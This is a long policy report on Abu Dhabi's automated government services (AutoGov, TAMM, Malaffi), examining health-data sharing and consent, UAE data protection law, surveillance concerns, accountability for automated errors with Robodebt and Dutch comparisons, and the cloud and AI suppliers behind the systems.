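Residents choose whether to switch on AutoGov, as Al Hassan told Rashid, so they control whether software renews a licence in their name. They have much less control over what the government knows about them, because AutoGov relies on records that other offices already hold, and those offices keep the records when a resident switches AutoGov off.

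### What a refusal covers

A car owner who declines automatic renewal has to open the app once a year and pay. The app then runs the same checks that AutoGov would have run, over the same links between offices. Declining therefore stops the automatic renewal but not the sharing of the owner's data.

A government can collect a fact about a person, share it between offices, combine it with other facts, and infer something the person never told anyone. People may accept some of these uses and not others. For example, a driver might be happy for the police to know which car they own but object to software that estimates their income from the car's model and their unpaid fines. AutoGov's automation levels seem to concern what the app may do, so they would give this driver no way to object.

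DGE, which approves the connections between government systems, makes most of the decisions about data sharing. According to Yovchev, Wesam Lootah considers setting clear guardrails before a system goes live the most important decision for public trust. Good guardrails would protect residents, but officials write them and can change them.

### How a medical record reaches Malaffi

Health records are the best case to examine closely because the emirate's health regulator has published many of its rules. Malaffi, Arabic for "my file", is a health information exchange that pools patient records from hospitals, clinics, laboratories and pharmacies. It opened in 2019 as a public-private partnership, according to the Department of Health – Abu Dhabi. A company belonging to the Abu Dhabi healthcare group M42 operates it.

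When a patient has a blood test at a small clinic, the clinic's software stores the result and sends a copy to Malaffi. The Department of Health – Abu Dhabi's *Health Information Exchange Standards 2026* require facilities to record these personal details in a standard form: Emirates ID and passport, name, date of birth, nationality, phone number and email, with home address to be added later. Malaffi uses them to match the result to the right file, so a cardiologist at a hospital can read it the next day. If the patient arrives there unconscious, the doctors can still find out about an allergy.

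TAMM also relies on the Emirates ID, so joining a health record to a traffic record would be technically easy, though that does not mean anyone has done it. AutoGov books health appointments, so it must connect to the health system in some way, but it is unclear how much medical information passes between them.

A patient can't avoid Malaffi by choosing a different clinic. Licensed facilities must join unless they have an exemption, as Rashid reports, and the regulator can suspend or withdraw the licence of one that misses its deadline to connect. The rule has a good medical reason, since a doctor who sees no allergy recorded in an incomplete file may assume that the patient has none.

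M42's *Malaffi reaches 3.5 billion clinical records* reports that the exchange has 12.7 million patient profiles, 3,072 facilities and 53,476 authorised users. Rashid dates the 3.5 billion records to August 2025, an average of about 275 per profile. There are three times as many profiles as people in the emirate, presumably because they include visitors, people from other emirates and the many foreign workers who have since left. Federal law requires health institutions to keep records for at least 25 years after a person's last treatment, so someone who last sees an Abu Dhabi doctor in 2026 and then returns to their home country will have a record there until at least 2051.

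The data in Malaffi has also become more sensitive. M42 has added mental health test results and more than 160,000 reports on how patients' genes affect their response to medicines. Genetic results can reveal information about a patient's relatives, who did not take the test.

The exchange also produces new information about patients. Zawya's *Department of Health and Malaffi use AI to predict patients future risk*, an official press release, describes the Patient Risk Profile, which estimates a patient's risk of diabetes, heart failure, kidney disease, high blood pressure and sudden events such as strokes. Its developers built statistical models from the emirate's pooled health data. The software applies these models to the patient's diagnoses, chronic conditions and laboratory results, and shows the doctor a score for each risk.

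The release describes scores for "each patient", so someone who sees a doctor about a sprained ankle may already have a stroke risk score. A doctor who notices a high score and acts on it could save the patient's life, but the patient may not have known that anyone was estimating their risk.

### Consent that is mandatory

Rashid found that Abu Dhabi's rules allow facilities to share medical data through Malaffi without written consent. The Department of Health – Abu Dhabi's *Policy on the Abu Dhabi Health Information Exchange (HIE)* (2020) is consistent with this finding and aims to make patients' participation "mandatory". The department's *Policies* web page, last updated in May 2026, still listed an exchange policy.

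The 2020 policy nevertheless requires hospitals to ask for consent. Their standard form must cover past and future records, and every facility that might send or receive the patient's data through the exchange. If consent is "unavailable for any reason", the facility must share the record anyway. The policy gives the example of old records, where tracing every former patient would be impractical. But "any reason" is broad enough to include a patient's refusal, and the department may have intended that.

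Facilities must also tell patients that sharing is part of their treatment. A form like this is useful as a notice but weak as consent, because signing it doesn't appear to change what happens to the record. The National's *Thousands more Abu Dhabi patients set to have medical records uploaded*, which covered the arrival of two large hospital groups, had already reported that patients would be told sharing was mandatory.

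In practice, hospitals may be more flexible. Patients can ask the provider that collected their records to limit sharing, according to Rashid. Mediclinic's *We are Guardians of Patient Privacy* mentions "specific processes" for patients who don't want their data on Malaffi, and Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi's *App Privacy Policy* says the app shares data with Malaffi only with consent. The regulator, the Department of Health – Abu Dhabi, says in *DoH AAMEN Programme* that its privacy standard ensures patients can control access to their data. It is unclear whether a hospital that receives an objection would keep the record out of Malaffi, hide it from some users, or tell the patient that it has to share it. The department could clear this up by publishing how many patients have objected and how many records were kept out.

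Dubai has a clearer rule. Its exchange also enrols patients automatically, but according to a leaflet from NABIDH (2021), participation is voluntary and patients can leave by filling out a form. Both emirates are under the same federal health law, so that law does not seem to prevent Abu Dhabi from offering a similar form.

The best argument for compulsion is that people who opt out are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 10% of patients have diabetes, and 30% of them opt out, compared with 10% of everyone else. The remaining records would show a diabetes rate of about 8% (0.07 ÷ 0.88), so planners would underestimate the need for treatment by about a fifth. Models trained on those records could have similar errors. However, patients could hide their files from other hospitals and still be included in anonymous statistics, which would avoid most of this problem.

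The policy bans hospitals from using data in the Malaffi exchange for marketing or commercial gain, and bars staff from opening the identifiable records of patients they aren't treating. The National reported that only the clinicians treating a patient would see the most sensitive details, such as HIV status or substance abuse. The operator can also designate "VIP" patients, whose files have tighter controls. Since the technology for these controls already exists, the department could offer them to any patient who asks.

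The data may be used for more than treatment, though. Hospitals may use it for "healthcare operations", which the policy defines to include audits, staff training, and business planning and development. The operator must also give patient data to the Department of Health for public health reporting, comparing treatments and designing payment reforms. Most of these are ordinary tasks for a health system, and some are valuable, but a patient who agrees to share a blood test with a cardiologist probably doesn't expect it to be used to design payment reforms.

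Users of Riayati, the federal health exchange, also gained access to Malaffi's data in an earlier phase of integration, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Ministry of Health and Prevention and Department of Health Abu Dhabi partnership*. This helps people who fall ill while visiting another emirate, but it increases the number of people who could misuse patient files.

The policy defines an audit log that records who opened what and when. Patients can already see their own medical data through an app, so the department could add a list of everyone who has opened their file. This would not let patients refuse anything, but a nurse tempted to look up a neighbour would know that the neighbour could find out.

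### Refusing the AI

Rashid could not establish whether patients may refuse AI analysis while still letting doctors use their records. The Department of Health – Abu Dhabi's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Standard* (2025) requires health institutions to have clear ways to obtain consent and to inform patients of their right to opt out of AI-driven services "where applicable", but it doesn't explain when that right applies. A hospital could reasonably let patients decline a chatbot that books appointments but treat the risk score as part of ordinary care.

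Even a patient with a clear right to refuse would need to know what they were refusing. A doctor could agree to ignore the score, which is easy but leaves it in the system for the next doctor. The operator could stop calculating it, which goes further and should not be difficult for one patient. Or the operator could remove the patient's history from the data used to build the models. This is harder, because a trained model keeps the effects of its training records until someone retrains it. One person's records usually make almost no difference to a model trained on millions, so most patients would probably care more about the score.

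Other parts of the standard would help patients if hospitals follow them. AI systems must be able to tell patients when AI contributes to a clinical decision, clinicians should have the final say, and every dataset must serve a defined task. The standard also forbids training a model on "production data", which normally means the live data in a working system. The risk models were trained on Malaffi's own records. Their developers may have used a separate, anonymised copy, which would probably satisfy the rule. If they didn't, it is unclear whether the rule applies, because the models came before the standard.

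### What the law protects

The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), the main federal statute, gives people rights similar to those in many other countries. They can find out what data an organisation processes and why, correct mistakes, and withdraw their consent at any time. They can also object to decisions made by software, especially ones with legal effects, and ask for a person to review them.

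None of these rights apply against the government. Article 2 exempts government data, government entities that control or process personal data, data held by security and judicial authorities, and health data covered by its own legislation. The critics who cited the exemption for government entities were right. In a car renewal, a private insurer has to follow this law, but the police and DGE do not.

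The law is less clear on state-owned companies. It explicitly covers them but exempts "government data" without defining the term. If a state-owned company processes TAMM records for DGE, a lawyer could argue either that the company must comply or that the data are exempt. The law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *Key Data and Cybersecurity Laws* (2025), reviewed that December, confirms that the law excludes government data, which is expected to be regulated separately.

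As far as this law is concerned, AutoGov's request for consent therefore seems to rest on DGE's own rules. Even if the law applied to DGE, AutoGov's users would probably have no right to object to its automated decisions. People lose that right if they consent to automated processing in advance, and switching on AutoGov would probably count as consent. They could still ask for a human review.

Health data are under the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Law No. (2) of 2019* (2019). Its central rule, in Article 16, is that anyone handling patient information must keep it confidential and may not use it for anything except health purposes without the patient's written approval. There are five exceptions:

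- insurers and other funders checking claims
- scientific and clinical research that does not reveal patients' identities
- measures to protect public health, the patient or people in contact with the patient
- requests from the competent judicial authorities
- requests from a health authority for inspection or public health

Under this rule, a hospital that sold patient lists to an advertiser would break the law. A diabetes risk score, however, almost certainly serves a health purpose and so needs no written approval under Article 16. An insurer that used the score to set somebody's premium would have a weaker legal case, since the exception for insurers concerns payment for care the patient has already received. The exception for judicial authorities matters most to critics of the government, and the article doesn't limit it to serious crimes or require notice to the patient.

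The law also restricts sending health data abroad and sets fines of 500,000 to 700,000 dirhams for violations. A later regulation added requirements to get consents and approvals before disclosing health information, according to JD Supra's *Cabinet Decision No. 32/2020*.

Al Tamimi & Company's *Abu Dhabi UAE issues standard on healthcare data privacy* summarises a September 2020 standard that covers hospitals, insurers and their suppliers. They must have a privacy policy, assess privacy risks and notify the health authorities within 24 hours of learning about a breach. A circular from the Department of Health – Abu Dhabi also requires them to report on their compliance every quarter. These duties benefit even patients who never hear about them, but they are owed to the regulator and give patients no role.

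### Who can hear a complaint

| Who the complaint is about | Main rules | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| A private car insurer | 2021 data protection law | UAE Data Office |
| The police or DGE | Exempt from the 2021 law | Nobody under that law |
| A licensed hospital | 2019 health data law and Abu Dhabi's health rules | Department of Health |
| The Department of Health | 2019 health data law and its own rules | Unclear |

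Even the insurer's customer may have difficulty making a complaint. The UAE Government's *Data protection laws* says the UAE Data Office "will act" as the federal regulator and will be responsible for preparing complaint systems. The page also refers to January 2022 as in the future, so it may be outdated. It is unclear whether the office now takes complaints from the public.

Under the 2019 health law, authorities can fine an institution up to one million dirhams or cancel its access to the central system. The institution can challenge the penalty before a committee and then in court. The law sets out no similar procedure for a patient whose record is misused. The patient can report a hospital to the Department of Health, which can investigate and punish it, but the department would also judge a complaint about its own use of the data.

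Sahatna, the health app of the Department of Health – Abu Dhabi, draws on Malaffi. Under the department's *Privacy Notice*, users may withdraw consent, but the department may continue to process their information if it has another legitimate reason. Users may also object, but the department can refuse in some cases. They may complain to "the relevant data protection regulator", which the notice does not name. Privacy notices in other countries often have similar exceptions, but they normally state where to send complaints.

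### The surveillance record

Legal limits protect people only if the security services respect them. Critics have reason to doubt that they will, given the UAE's record, although the best-known cases involve phones rather than government services.

In August 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that the Emirati human rights campaigner Ahmed Mansoor had received text messages promising secrets about torture in UAE prisons. A link in the messages would have installed Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Citizen Lab thought the UAE government had probably sent them. In 2018 a court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison over social media posts.

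In January 2019 Reuters described Project Raven, in which former American intelligence staff helped the UAE hack the phones and computers of foreign governments, militants and human rights activists. Anwar Gargash, then a minister of state, replied that the country had a "cyber capability" to protect itself but did not target American citizens or friendly countries. In September 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US criminal charges over hacking work for a UAE company, which makes this the best supported of the cases.

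The ToTok case is closer to TAMM, because people installed the app for convenience. In December 2019 *The New York Times*, citing American officials, reported that the UAE government was using the free calling app to track its users' conversations and movements. Many residents had welcomed ToTok because the country blocked most of its rivals. The telecommunications regulator said that the UAE's laws prohibit unlawful interception, and the app's co-founder denied the report. In July 2021 a group of news organisations linked the UAE to the targeting of journalists and others with Pegasus spyware. The foreign ministry called the allegations categorically false.

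These cases date from before AutoGov, and none of them involved TAMM or Malaffi. Linked government records would add little to what a government can learn by hacking a campaigner's phone. They are more useful for searching a whole population, for example to list everyone of one nationality who visited a certain clinic. The hacking cases don't show that officials have searched records this way, but they make it harder to rely on the government's assurances alone, especially since the data protection law exempts the security authorities.

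The more than 625 road cameras that Lootah described to Yovchev are a milder case. The AI that checks their footage for hazards can detect a stalled lorry without identifying the driver, but other software could read number plates or recognise faces in the same footage. Drivers can't opt out, and a system that ignored some cars would miss their accidents, so protecting drivers' privacy depends on limiting how the footage is kept and used. The government could publish how long it keeps the recordings, whether the police may search them and who has to approve a search.

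### What the Edelman survey can show

Supporters can cite in response the 2026 Edelman survey, in which 86% of people in the UAE trusted the government, compared with 53% across 28 countries. Rashid describes these as 28 other countries, but Edelman's yearly survey normally covers 28 including the UAE, so the 53% is probably an average that includes it. If so, the average for the other 27 would be about 52%.

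Edelman normally surveys just over 1,000 people online in each country. They rate their trust in the government from 1 to 9, and anyone who answers 6 or more counts as trusting it. With a random sample of that size, chance would move the UAE figure by only about two points either way. Who takes part is a bigger source of uncertainty, because an online survey is likely to reach office workers more easily than labourers who live in company housing. Those labourers are among the people with the most to lose from a mistake in a government record.

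Some people may also say they trust the government because it is the safe answer. In a country where online criticism has led to prison sentences, answering a stranger's question about the government can seem risky even if the survey is anonymous. If the true level of trust were 72%, and half of those who distrusted the government said they trusted it, the survey would find 86%. The published figure doesn't show whether this happened, and the true level could well be close to 86%. Many residents have moved from countries with worse public services and have good reasons to be satisfied.

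Researchers can use a list experiment for such questions. They give half the sample three harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half gets the same list plus "I trust the government". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.6, the difference of 0.7 means that about 70% agree with the extra statement, and nobody has had to reveal their own answer.

Even with more candid answers, Edelman's survey would measure trust in the government as a whole, because its trust question did not mention AutoGov, Malaffi or the sharing of records between offices. People who trust the government to run good hospitals may still not want a dermatologist to read their psychiatric history. Others may switch on AutoGov to save time even though they distrust the government. To learn what residents think about their data, researchers would first have to ask whether they knew that clinics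 send their records to Malaffi and that software uses those records to estimate their risk of a stroke.

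## Who answers when an automated service is wrong

Abu Dhabi's officials say that people, not software, are responsible when an automated service makes a mistake. Wesam Lootah told Fast Company Middle East that AI systems start actions "within clearly defined mandates" while "human beings and institutions" remain ultimately accountable. According to Pereira, Amr Kamel, who runs the UAE business of Microsoft, a supplier, told a GITEX audience in December 2026 that AI can recommend and assist but a human decides. On the same panel, Saud Al Dhawyani of DGE said that human accountability "needs to be strengthened". A supportive opinion article in The National (2026) lists deciding who is accountable when AI systems fail as a major challenge for governments.

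### Where a person decides

The official position suits permits and medical treatment fairly well. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that in the food import pilot an official makes the final decision and can trace each AI finding to a regulation. Ruba Al Hassan told Rashid that diagnosis and treatment remain the doctor's job "because the doctor can add context". A doctor may know, for example, that a patient's blood sugar was high because of a short course of steroids. In both cases a professional reviews the file before anything happens, and the applicant or patient can ask that professional for reasons.

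Responsibility is harder to assign for renewals and payments. AutoGov renews trade licences and disability cards and pays routine utility bills without a request from the user, according to Fast Company Middle East. DGE can accept responsibility for a wrong renewal, but no official decided to make it. Lootah promises that a human steps in immediately "if an escalation is needed", but someone has to notice the problem first. That will often be a user who switched AutoGov on to avoid thinking about renewals. For example, a disabled person might not learn that their card has lapsed until a parking inspector checks it.

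DGE expects that officials will make fewer decisions as AI takes over routine tasks, but that each decision will matter more. It calls this the "lighter workforce paradox" in an October 2026 report covered by Aletihad. The routine tasks still matter because there are so many of them.

### What a small error rate adds up to

Lootah described 96% of TAMM's 17 million yearly transactions to Yovchev as autonomous. If no official looks at them, about 16.3 million transactions a year run unattended. DGE does not appear to publish an error rate, but if one in a thousand were wrong, there would be about 16,000 mistakes a year, or 45 a day. At one in 10,000 there would be about 1,600 a year, and at one in a hundred about 163,000.

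The government could have people check every transaction. At one minute each, the checks would take 272,000 hours a year, which is the work of about 150 full-time employees and less than 4% of the staff hours that DGE says TAMM saves. But each checker would see 480 files in an eight-hour day and a real mistake only every second day. Few people could stay alert through that, and a minute is too short to investigate anything.

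Checking a random sample more carefully would work better. If one transaction in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. The sample is much less likely to reveal a fault that affects a small group. If the software mishandles 500 transactions a year because the users' names have two common spellings, the same sample has about a 9% chance of including any of them. Those users' complaints are more likely to reveal the fault, as long as somebody compares them instead of closing each one separately.

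### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt, an Australian scheme begun in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments, used simple arithmetic, not AI. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and nothing while claiming benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income. The government treated the difference as a debt unless the person could disprove it, often with payslips from years earlier.

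In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

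People who appealed could win their own cases without stopping the scheme. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most other recipients never heard about them. The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

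The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these staff received no explanation of the scores. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to prove they had paid their full share of the fees, could have to repay a whole year's benefit.

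A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways, including in the risk model. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The courts had not protected them, since the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019.

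### How far Abu Dhabi resembles them

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | AutoGov renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did or does | Calculated debts from average income | Scored applications for risk | Renews documents and pays bills |
| Typical sum at stake | About A$4,000 | Often tens of thousands of euros | A fee, bill or fine |
| Check by an official beforehand | Usually none | Yes, without reasons for the score | Apparently none |
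| What the person had or has to do | Disprove the debt | Prove every payment | Notice the mistake and report it |

Renewing a licence is very different from accusing someone of fraud. An AutoGov user has asked for the service, usually wants the same result as the government and can often get a refund if something goes wrong. A family that loses its childcare benefit may have to give up a job or borrow money long before an appeal succeeds. The Australian and Dutch governments also expected to save money by recovering debts, which gave them a financial motive to find them.

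AutoGov most resembles Robodebt if it pays a fine that the driver would have contested, although Robodebt's victims at least received a demand before they paid.

Other plans could bring Abu Dhabi closer to the Dutch case. The Department of Government Enablement has described AI that analyses business activity in real time to give firms "instant guidance" on compliance. A wrong suggestion about a fire extinguisher wastes a few minutes of a restaurant's time, but if the same analysis triggered fines or inspections, the restaurant would have to contest a score.

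Abu Dhabi also has weaker outside checks than Australia or the Netherlands, as Freedom House's scores for courts and media suggest. Australian lawyers, Dutch journalists and members of both parliaments kept pressing after the departments insisted their systems were sound. Both scandals still lasted for years, so a similar failure in Abu Dhabi could last longer.

### Whether officials correct faulty advice

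The Dutch affair suggests that putting an official between the software and the public isn't enough. Several experiments have tested how well people catch a machine's mistakes.

A 2026 study by Jennah Gosciak and colleagues is the closest to everyday government work. The researchers gave caseworkers at Los Angeles charities difficult questions about food stamps, an American benefit. Caseworkers without help answered 49% correctly. Those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time scored 27 percentage points higher. But when the chatbot was wrong on questions that caseworkers usually found easy, their accuracy fell by about two-thirds.

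In the same experiment, caseworkers given nearly perfect advice still got about a quarter of the answers wrong because they rejected correct suggestions. Human review is therefore an imperfect safeguard, because officials who can overrule good software will sometimes introduce mistakes.

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people trust algorithms too much. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In an earlier experiment, 904 members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment did not, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had just made them wary. Officials may therefore be able to learn caution, though it is unclear how long the effect of a scandal lasts.

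Training alone seems to be weaker protection. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor could consult a language model's advice on six cases. For half the doctors, the advice on three of those cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct advice. The trial was small, but DGE should not assume that the AI courses its staff have completed will make them good at catching mistakes.

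Bias may be especially hard to catch. In an experiment reported by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one application at a time has little chance of noticing that the software treats one nationality worse than another, because the pattern appears only across many applications.

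These studies used invented cases. Officials handling real ones may take more care because a family depends on the answer, but they may also have less time. In 2022, Ben Green, an American researcher, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them. Green proposed that an agency should have to show that its oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

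DGE could cheaply test how often officials catch the AI's mistakes by adding files with known mistakes to their queues. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If officials caught 60 of 100 planted mistakes, and the AI was wrong in 1% of real cases, about 0.4% of decisions would still be wrong after review. This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones and that officials add none of their own.

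### How reliably AI agents do routine work

When no official reviews a task, the result depends on how consistently the software gets it right. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published τ-bench, a test in which AI agents change orders and flight bookings for simulated customers while following a company's written rules. This is fairly close to administrative work. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks. When it attempted each shopping task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them.

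Models have improved greatly since then, so those scores are out of date, but repeating the same task is still a good test. Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton examined 14 models in February 2026 and found that reliability, including consistency, had improved much less than general ability. If an agent handles each renewal correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake over ten yearly renewals.

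A basic AutoGov renewal may need only fixed rules, in which case these results have little bearing on it. They matter more if AutoGov also has to interpret an insurer's letter or choose between policies. DGE could limit the risk by letting an agent prepare those steps and having ordinary software check the amount, the account and the vehicle before any money moves.

### What a resident can do

Suppose AutoGov pays another driver's 600-dirham fine with a user's money, and the user wants it back. The obvious first step is to contact support, which Lootah told Fast Company Middle East is available by telephone or video.

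The helpline could then send the complaint to the police, who hold the traffic record. But the police may find that their record is correct and TAMM matched the fine to the wrong person. The bank may reply that it followed TAMM's instruction. The resident used one app but now has to deal with three institutions, and Lootah's assurance that "institutions" stay accountable does not specify which one should pay. DGE does not appear to have published a refund policy for AutoGov or a deadline for correcting its mistakes. DGE could refund the user first and recover the money from whichever body was at fault.

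The Department of Government Enablement's *Terms of Use* exclude liability for damage from errors or delays, even in cases of negligence. Where the law does not allow this, they limit compensation to what the person paid to access the site, presumably nothing. The terms cover the department's website, not TAMM, but they are a discouraging precedent. A similar clause for AutoGov would be much harder to defend, because users would be letting the government spend their money rather than just reading a web page.

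A resident who can't resolve a problem with the department could ask for a formal review or go to court. Abu Dhabi's courts hear administrative claims against the government, and a judge can examine a decision whether a clerk or a program made it. But legal challenges usually have deadlines, which an AutoGov user could miss by ignoring a notification that looks routine. Few people would sue over 600 dirhams anyway, so the complaint system is the only practical remedy for small mistakes.

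TAMM keeps a street repair report open until the resident confirms the fix. DGE could extend this rule to disputed renewals and payments, so that a complaint would close only when the user confirmed that the money or registration was back, not when the department considered the matter resolved.

### The rules for government AI

The UAE now has a law on AI in government, but it covers federal entities. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, describes a decree-law that the Cabinet issued in December 2026. Federal entities may use AI to make decisions without each law having to be amended, but the AI may not exercise discretion that the law gives to an official. The entities must assess the risks before and during use, and match human oversight to those risks. They must also tell people when AI has played a substantive role in preparing a decision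 that affects them legally.

Al Bayan reports that the duty to tell people is subject to secrecy and security. The law protects rights to complain, object and appeal where other laws already provide them, so it doesn't seem to create new ones. It also excludes tools that only analyse information or make suggestions, if they cannot choose a course of action or carry it out through other systems. The Dutch risk model only produced scores for officials, so a similar tool in a UAE ministry might fall outside the law.

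Neither account mentions emirate governments, so the law probably does not apply to DGE when it renews an Abu Dhabi trade licence. But a federal authority issues the national identity card, and that authority must follow the law. The law also covers outside bodies that do federal work, so DGE might have to follow it when AutoGov renews a card. Two renewals in the same app could therefore have different legal protections, and few users would know.

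The AI standard from Abu Dhabi's health regulator gives clinicians the final say. DGE does not appear to have published similar rules for the rest of the government. It could specify in a short document which services may run unattended, which decisions need an official and how long a department has to correct a mistake. Lootah told Yovchev that each deployment involves "explicit decisions" about where AI supports a professional and where the human has full authority, so DGE may only need to publish decisions it has already made.

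Every Abu Dhabi government entity has a Chief Data and AI Officer, according to the Department of Government Enablement. The officer is responsible for the entity's AI adoption, governance and innovation. These duties can conflict. An officer judged by the number of new AI systems has a reason not to suspend one that is making mistakes. For the same reason, banks usually separate the people who sell loans from those who control risk. It is unclear whether the officers can stop a system by themselves, or whether residents can contact them.

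There appears to be no public record of errors by AutoGov or the government's other AI systems. With millions of transactions a year, the systems probably do make mistakes that nobody publishes. After its scandal, the Dutch government opened a public register of the algorithms its agencies use. Abu Dhabi could go further and also list serious failures, how many people each one affected and when the responsible department fixed it.

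### Mistakes on paper

The strongest reply to these concerns is that offices without automation also make mistakes, and people forget deadlines. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that its own officials' errors caused about £1 billion of benefit overpayments in the year to March 2025, less than half a percent of spending. A clerk can mistype a plate number or lose a certificate, and often leaves less evidence of what went wrong than software does.

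Forgetting can be expensive too. Under the UAE's 2017 traffic rules, driving with an expired registration could bring a 500-dirham fine and a week without the car. Suppose 3% of 100,000 owners would renew late without help, while AutoGov would miss the deadline for one in a thousand. It would cut the number of late renewals from 3,000 to 100. Even if the software's mistakes were ten times as common, owners as a group would be much better off. (These rates are invented, since DGE has published neither.)

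Reminders could achieve part of this. TAMM already warns users when a driving licence or identity card is about to expire, according to the Department of Government Enablement. If reminders cut late renewals from 3,000 to 1,000, AutoGov would prevent another 900, not 2,900. That would still help, especially people who are ill, travelling or overwhelmed when the reminder arrives.

The 100 owners whom AutoGov fails would have a stronger complaint than people who forgot the deadline, because the government had told them they could stop thinking about it. DGE could promise to pay any resulting fines. If all 100 owners were fined 500 dirhams, the promise would cost 50,000 dirhams, or half a dirham for each car.

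## Who controls the computers and models underneath

DGE runs TAMM, but it relies on outside companies for the chips, the cloud software and some of the AI models behind the government's services. A few companies, several of them American, supply most of these. Residents' access to a licence or a medical appointment therefore depends partly on contracts, foreign laws and data centres that few of them know about.

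### What the services run on

When a driver renews a car registration, the app uses programs and records on government computers. DGE is moving those programs and records to the sovereign cloud it ordered from Microsoft and Core42 in March 2025. Core42's cloud runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, with an added set of controls called Insight, according to G42.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan attended the signing as Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of its AI council, according to the Department of Government Enablement. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that he also controls G42. He therefore has authority over both the customer and the supplier. G42 is unlikely to cut the government off as a result, but the department may find it hard to demand a lower price or penalise G42 for poor work.

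Officials often mention that the cloud can handle 11 million interactions a day. This figure is capacity rather than actual traffic, since u.ae (2025) describes a system "capable of processing" that many. TAMM's 18 million transactions a year come to about 49,000 a day, less than half a percent of 11 million. However, the 11 million also covers exchanges between government entities, and one renewal could involve several. *Abu Dhabi gov't partners with Microsoft and Core42 to implement sovereign cloud* (w.media, 2025) gave a capacity of half a million a day for the same agreement, so the definition of an interaction may have changed.

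Abu Dhabi also has a Unified Government Data Centre, launched with the Emirati telecommunications group e&, to host what the Department of Government Enablement (DGE) calls critical government data. A data centre is a building full of computers, and a cloud service can run across several of these buildings. The government could keep its most sensitive records in the e& centre and the rest in Core42's cloud, but DGE doesn't explain in its review of 2025 how records are divided between the two.

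TAMM 3.0 used OpenAI's language models and another called Jais. The emirate also has Falcon, a family of language models from its Advanced Technology Research Council, a government research body. The council's institute has released many of the Falcon models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained models and run them on their own computers.

### The OpenAI agreements of November 2026

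OpenAI's role grew on 2 November 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements. Gulf News lists them:

| Partners | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government and OpenAI | Machine-Readable Government |
| ADNOC (the state oil company), G42 and OpenAI | AI for oil and gas operations and investment decisions |
| Mubadala (a state investment company), Inception42 and OpenAI | Analysing investments and their risks |
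| Inception42 and OpenAI | Five years of work to spread AI in government, business and education |

Under the five-year agreement, OpenAI provides engineers and its most advanced models, while Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, adds consultants and its own AI products. The agreement covers the whole UAE and runs until about the end of 2031, four years after the digital strategy ends. Gulf News doesn't mention a price or whether Inception42 may offer competing models to the same customers.

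G42 or its subsidiary is a partner in three of the four agreements, and OpenAI is in all four. A serious fault in OpenAI's models could therefore affect a food inspector, an oil company and a state investor at the same time. Sharing a supplier also has advantages. For example, if ADNOC's engineers find that a new model misreads tables, the food authority could learn of the problem before it approves a shipment.

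### What "sovereign" can mean

A government can call its cloud sovereign because the data stay in the country, because it holds the encryption keys, because local staff operate the machines, or because no foreign law binds the supplier. A cloud can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them.

Abu Dhabi's clearest evidence of control is that the food import pilot runs in UAE data centres, so an importer's certificate doesn't have to be sent to America for a model to read it. However, the official statement in Gulf News covers "real-time model computation", when the model produces its answer, and doesn't specify where OpenAI stores any record of the request afterwards.

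Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. If Abu Dhabi alone holds the keys, a supplier under a foreign court order could hand over only scrambled files. But ordinary software has to unscramble a record to use it, so whoever controls the running machine may be able to read it then. Some newer processors reduce this risk by keeping data encrypted in memory. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that Insight lets government entities "maintain data sovereignty", but this phrase doesn't specify who holds the keys.

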